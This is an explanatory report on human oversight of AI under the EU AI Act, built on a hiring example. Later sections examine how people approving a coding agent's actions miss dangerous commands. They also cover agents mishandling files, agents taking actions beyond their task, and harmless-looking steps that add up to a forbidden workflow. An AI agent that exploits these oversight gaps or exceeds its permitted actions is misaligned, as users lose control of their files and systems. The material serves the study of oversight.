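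Research on AI systems that review scientific papers offers some lessons about planting errors. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were too easy to catch, and the researcher made harder ones partly by deleting necessary text. Supervisors could do the same with an interview transcript by cutting the end of an answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used errors at three levels of severity and included a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms, and an employer should include clean files for the same reason.

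Planted errors can damage trust if managers discover them by accident. The employer can reduce this risk by telling managers that some cases are tests, without saying which, and by using poor results to improve training or workloads before considering discipline. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known wrong cases in training, where nobody has to be deceived.

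#### Review time

Time stamps can expose reviews that were too fast to be real. If a manager rejects 200 applicants in ten minutes, she has spent an average of three seconds on each and hasn't watched their recorded interviews. But a longer time proves little, because she may have left the file open during lunch. A log of whether she played an interview is better evidence, though she can play it without listening.

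Making people slow down or watching them more closely has limited value. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they were forced to wait before answering. In another, recording people on video improved detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

### Testing for compliance with the AI Act

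Once the high-risk rules apply, someone will have to decide how much of this evidence is enough. In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe approaches ranging from simple checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has adequate training, whether someone has warned her about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, and whether there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a current example. Its questions include whether the design keeps a human in control of individual decisions and how overseers learn of anomalies.

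Checklists require few resources and can reveal that a stop button or a training course is missing. But the manager in the ICO's case study would pass an item on training because her employer had taught her to review every score, though she didn't do so. It's also unclear when a checklist is complete, since auditors could always add items, such as the overseer's skills or her maximum hours. Langer and colleagues note that it's unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

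In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly. Researchers could also compare two designs, for example by showing the score with and without an explanation. Such experiments test what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but they require money and people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over to another setting. Managers who detect errors well when hiring shop assistants may do worse when hiring engineers, and a software update or a change of staff could make the results out of date.

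A small employer could hardly afford this. The provider could run one study for all its customers, but the study couldn't reproduce each customer's workload. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts might settle whether the human fallback is real. An employer buying the interview system now could use the contract to require the provider to share its test results.

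Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because an employer whose managers approve everything unread may still get clear results from the checklist. A small blind review of random cases would be a better way to decide when to run an experiment. If the reviewers found many missed errors, the employer could pay for an experiment to find out why.

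### Proving automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the manager's workload and much of her training. They think the employer's duties under Article 26(2) plausibly include making her aware of the bias.

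Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with Article 14 just by adding a sentence to the manual that warns people about trusting computers too much. In their view, the article requires oversight to be effective, so a measure has to work, and evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the provider failed.

When a manager agrees with an AI's score, it is hard to tell from that one decision whether the manager deferred to the score or reached the same view independently. Experiments can separate these possibilities statistically. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study in which forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI help. The study attributed 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias.

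Repeating a manager's work as an experiment for a court would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier favour expert witnesses, who would instead examine the working conditions, including what the manager knew about the bias and how quickly she decided. Spending three seconds per applicant would be strong evidence of inattention, but it wouldn't prove that any particular rejection was wrong.

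Proving that case review works requires an agreed correct outcome, which hiring often lacks. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's rule. The employer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind a court to the provider's figure.

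The example also shows that a fixed threshold means little in a small group. If every applicant had the same 35 percent chance of selection, one sex or the other would still fall below the 80 percent threshold in about 70 percent of such batches. A manager who accepted the system's selection might have been biased towards the AI, or might have understood that such a gap often arises by chance.

Trying to prevent automation bias can also make reviewers distrust the system too much. A provider worried about liability could attach a warning to every score, leading managers to reject more of the accurate ones. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the harm from those mistakes would fall on the employer and the people affected. The override rate would also rise, which a careless auditor could mistake for better oversight.

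### Which standard review should meet

Even with good measurements, the employer has to decide what counts as success. Suppose a manager who assesses applicants without the AI misjudges 10 percent of them, and that she does equally well on the cases where she sets a score aside. For 1,000 applicants, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the unaided manager? |
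|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | – | Yes |
| Manager alone | 100 | No | – |
| Manager accepts every score | 50 | No | Yes |
| Manager rejects 130 scores at random | About 57 | No | Yes |
| Manager rejects 130 scores and catches 35 errors | 28 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, 15 errors get past the manager, and she misjudges 13 of the 130 applicants she assesses herself.

Requiring the manager and the AI together to do no worse than the manager alone is too weak a standard here. The AI is better than she is, so she could meet the standard by accepting every score. The standard is more useful as a safeguard against a failing system, like the one in the heart-sound experiment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another experiment in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them.

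A stricter test is whether the manager and the AI together do *better than the AI alone*. They do if the manager's error rate on the cases she takes over is lower than the AI's error rate on those same cases. For the careful manager's cases, the AI's error rate is 27 percent, so she can misjudge up to about a quarter of them and still improve the results.

The same habits would fail the test with the better system from the earlier example, which gets only 10 scores in 1,000 wrong. Just 7 percent of the scores she rejected would be wrong, and she would misjudge 10 percent of those applicants herself. The total would rise from 10 wrong decisions to about 14. If she rejected only the most suspicious scores, as the formula for the best threshold recommends, the total would instead fall to about eight.

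The employer can make these comparisons on a sample of past cases. The log contains the AI's score and the manager's final decision, and other managers can assess the same recordings without seeing the score. A separate panel has to decide the right answers, because if the unaided managers' verdicts counted as the right answers, their accuracy would automatically be 100 percent.

Neither comparison accounts for how much harm each mistake causes. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to the aim in Article 14(2) of preventing or minimising risks. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong scores are too low and 25 are too high. One manager checks only high scorers and corrects 20 of the inflated scores, leaving 30 errors. Another checks only low scorers and corrects 15 of the scores that were too low, leaving 35 errors. If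 a wrongful rejection counts as five units of harm and an unnecessary interview as one, the first manager leaves 130 units of harm and the second leaves 75.

A manager who doesn't improve accuracy when the AI is working may still prevent a great deal of harm by taking over when it fails. Gaube and colleagues call this *handover* and treat it as the least demanding form of effective oversight. The employer can test how well managers do it by switching off the scores for a day and having a panel check their decisions.

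Less harm overall is the best standard for a high-risk system. The other two standards are checks on whether the review contributes anything and whether the AI is making people's decisions worse. To measure overall harm, the employer has to weight each kind of mistake, and applicants might choose different weights from a group leader with vacancies to fill. The employer should set the weights before it sees the results, so that it can't choose ones that favour its existing arrangement.

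## How much should rest on the person reviewing the case

If tests show that hiring managers miss most of the wrong scores, the employer can try to improve their review or rely on it less. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues for relying less on human review. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His criticism concerns case-level oversight, because he defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output.

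### Green's argument and proposal

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies ask of them. London police, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame, because an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

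Green also objects that requiring a human reviewer makes a poor system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

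Under his alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it:

1. The agency checks whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this group, however accurate it becomes.
2. It judges how much discretion the decision needs. Applying a fixed rule needs little, while weighing conflicting goals in an unusual case needs a lot.
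3. It judges whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. Tests must show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and its code, training data and development must be open to scrutiny.
4. If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency tests them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners.
5. It plans how to monitor the arrangement afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
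6. It publishes its reasons and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its city departments to do this for surveillance technology since 2018.

The second and third steps together determine what role the algorithm may have:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm isn't trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
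| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Hiring needs a good deal of discretion, and the interview system mistranscribes accented speech, so according to Green's table the employer shouldn't use its scores. If the provider fixed the transcriber and the system passed its tests, the employer would still need evidence that managers choose better with the scores than without them. Promising that a manager will look at every score wouldn't be enough in either case.

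Green's requirements go well beyond the AI Act's. Under Article 27, a public body must describe its oversight measures and notify the authority, but it doesn't have to show that the measures work or wait for public approval. A private employer has no obvious equivalent of a city council vote, though it could follow the first five steps.

Moving responsibility to the institution also depends on the institution acting on what it learns. DUO, for example, didn't properly investigate years of warnings about bias. An agency that wants an algorithm has a reason to write a favourable justification, so the approach relies heavily on the public review. Johann Laux supports much of Green's approach but warns that where people disagree about what is fair, a written justification may create an illusion of certainty.

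### Blame for the nearest person

A company or agency that relies on a case reviewer can also blame her when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though she may have had little control over what happened.

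At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error.

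In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's own software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Laux discusses the case in a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. The driver had been streaming a television show and ended up taking all the blame. Laux asks why anyone designed a job so boring that a person would want to watch television while doing it, though he doesn't excuse her.

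Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame right after a highly publicised accident, and that the risk is also higher if they had some sign of trouble, even one that was hard to interpret. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame. She also writes about public perceptions in the United States rather than legal liability.

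A rejected job applicant is unlikely to make headlines, and Laux notes that she may not know whether to blame the manager, the developer or the chief executive. But the warning about poor audio alerts the hiring manager to a possible problem. If the manager clicks past 200 warnings in an afternoon and one of those applicants sues, the log will show that the manager had been warned. An employer that adds warnings without giving managers time to act on them may catch few extra errors while making the managers easier to blame.

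Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green wouldn't excuse operators completely, but he would judge them less harshly if the agency shouldn't have been using the system, or if nobody could reasonably have overseen it as the agency expected.

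### Call screeners who saw past a faulty score

Some people who review individual cases do correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave screeners a risk score of 1 to 20 for most reports. It also flagged the highest-risk cases for "mandatory" investigation, which screeners could skip only with a supervisor's approval.

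The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong data into some scores. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which the screener had a real choice.

Screeners investigated 66 percent of all cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because social workers who followed up on the investigated cases in this range provided services in more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

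The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the cases the tool had flagged by mistake, and showed no clear sign of discounting inflated scores outside the highest range. The glitch was also often mild, and a "correct" score is only the one the tool should have displayed, which could itself have been wrong about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so people trained with it from the start might do worse. The researchers suggest screeners might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Because it didn't, they apparently made up for the glitch case by case without knowing it existed,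 and someone had to examine the software to fix it.

Green mentions this study as an exception and cites other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. A plausible explanation for the difference is that some reviewers know things the algorithm doesn't. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals saw only a short table about each applicant, and they did not correct a biased AI.

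A randomised trial in American child protection supports this explanation. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some reported families but not for others (n = 4,681). The tool calculated the score from records the teams could already see. The teams also knew what the caller had just alleged, and they could ignore the score.

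Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although their teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool led them to discuss things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the main result because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided. The teams had about five members each, so a hiring manager working alone might not do as well.

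### A claim to individual consideration

Suppose the system rejects the applicant who spent six years organising supplies for a relief agency, and nobody looks at her file. She could object even if the system is more accurate on average than the manager, because nobody considered what was unusual about her.

Green traces this objection to a tension in public services, where officials should apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to each person's circumstances. He accepts Reuben Binns's argument that justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites Aziz Huq, who argues against a general right to have a human make the decision.

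Supervisors who study thousands of scores can't meet the applicant's claim, because they don't look at her particular reasons. This is a reason to review individual cases even if doing so doesn't reduce the total number of errors. But giving reviewers more discretion also makes it easier for them to act on prejudice, as the American judges' treatment of Black defendants shows, and other applicants have a claim to fair treatment too. To meet the applicant's claim, a reviewer also has to give her case real attention rather than hurriedly click "reject".

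Human review on request would take much less time than reviewing everyone. But Green points out that requesting a review puts the burden on people after a decision has harmed them, and many don't know how to request one or can't afford to. The employer could reduce this problem by asking applicants, before it decides, whether anything about their recording or career needs a person's attention. The woman from the relief agency could then explain her experience, though an applicant who doesn't know about a transcription error still couldn't report it.

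### Designing roles for people who may fail

Laux takes a middle position. He would keep human overseers but design their jobs on the assumption that they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and separated powers make a government more trustworthy because they don't depend on every official being competent and honest. Unlike Green, he applies the same distrust to auditors and others who review decisions afterward.

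His distinction between first-degree overseers, who can affect the initial decision, and second-degree overseers, who can only correct it later, gives four problem areas:

| Problem area | Example from hiring | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer lacks competence | The manager can't tell wrong scores from right ones | Evidence that managers can do the job; appeals and liability; openness about how review works; possibly group decisions |
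| Second-degree overseer lacks competence | An auditor doesn't know enough statistics to find a bias | The same remedies, possibly with competition between oversight bodies |
| First-degree overseer has bad incentives | The group leader rewards the manager only for speed | Tests of how incentives affect review; group decisions; appeals and liability; openness |
| Second-degree overseer has bad incentives | An auditor goes easy on the provider to win the next contract | The same remedies, plus rotating auditors and limiting each body's powers |

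Some of these remedies conflict. Changing auditors every two years makes it harder for the provider to win one over, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Group decisions can improve accuracy or reduce it. If three managers each judge 70 percent of scores correctly and independently, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time, but that falls to about 35 percent if each manager is right only 40 percent of the time. Three managers also take three times as many hours, and if they share the same bias, the extra two add little.

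Laux questions the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches. A second officer may guard against a dishonest colleague, but Laux thinks combining only two people's judgements would not improve accuracy much, and he suggests adding a third person.

He designed these remedies mainly for public institutions and offers them as principles, without tests of how well they work. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he says he would like researchers to test every oversight policy, though he acknowledges that this is slow and expensive.

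### Too many decisions, or too little time

Even a skilled and well-motivated reviewer needs time. The total is easy to calculate:

reviewing hours = number of decisions × minutes per decision ÷ 60

The employer in the hiring example has 50 managers and 1,000 applicants a week. Suppose the number of applicants rises to 10,000:

| Applicants a week | Minutes per applicant | Total hours a week | Hours per manager |
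|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 250 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 250 | 5 |

In the second row, reviewing takes more than a full working week. In the third, the managers keep their old hours but have 90 seconds for each applicant. That isn't enough to watch an interview, but the employer could still claim that a person looks at everyone.

Hiring more reviewers solves this problem if the employer can pay for them, but it doesn't help when a system acts faster than anyone can react. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, where engineers have to set limits in advance because no driver could approve each squirt of fuel. A hiring decision can wait a few days, so the interview system has a problem of volume but not of speed.

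### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents can have both problems. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask permission before steps that could do damage. If an agent asks 300 times a day and the programmer spends a minute on each request, approvals take five hours. At ten seconds each, they take 50 minutes, but ten seconds is rarely long enough to work out what a complicated command will do.

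*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to do their own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Some users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

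People who review an AI's actions one at a time can approve dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent, reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

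The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test. Without that number, the comparison shows what share of dangerous commands the people and the check each caught, but not how well either distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

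A request can also be impossible to judge on its own, because the information needed may lie outside it (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, a user might reasonably let an agent read a customer list and later let it send an email, without realising that the email contains the list. As in the manager's difficulty with group fairness, each step looks acceptable and only the combination is wrong.

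### What selective review gains and loses

A person can review only the riskiest actions instead of every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and compares a system that sends her five actions a day with one that sends her 500. It argues that the system sending 500 can be less safe because she'll be approving requests out of habit by the time a dangerous one appears.

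Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. If a reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions among the first 50 and 5 percent after that, as in Anthropic's test, she'll stop about one every three days. Now suppose an automated filter sends her only 20 actions, including four of the five dangerous ones. If she catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions she sees, she'll stop about two every three days, but she'll still miss most of them.

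To do much better, the reviewer needs clearer information as well as fewer requests. If each flag comes with a reason and she then catches 80 percent of the dangerous actions flagged, she'll stop about three a day. She still can't stop the fifth dangerous action, because the filter doesn't flag it and she never sees it. Checking 20 of the 480 unflagged actions at random would give her only a 4 percent chance of finding it that day, but over several months such checks would show a supervisor what kinds of danger the filter misses.

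Users can also set the filter themselves by writing rules about what an agent may do, but this doesn't always protect them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who wrote rules saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under their rules.

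Asking people to review a plan may engage them more than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they review plans well, since they may reject some for reasons unrelated to safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms now offer more than approve-or-reject choices, including plan review and warnings about irreversible actions. It also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

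*Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests telling users whether they could undo an action. An employer could apply this to hiring, where a wrongful rejection is harder to undo than an unnecessary interview. If managers have time to review only 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, they should therefore spend most of it on people the system would reject. They could concentrate on those with poor audio or a score just below the cutoff and add a random sample of the others.

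They would still miss many applicants whose transcripts are fluent but wrong, as well as people with unusual careers and very low scores. Automatically rejecting the people nobody reviewed would also raise the problem of solely automated decisions under the GDPR. If the employer can't pay for enough reviewers, it could use the system for fewer vacancies or narrow the pool with simple requirements that it can explain, such as a necessary licence. If it relies on the scores anyway, it has to justify them by testing the system, because no manager will check most of them.
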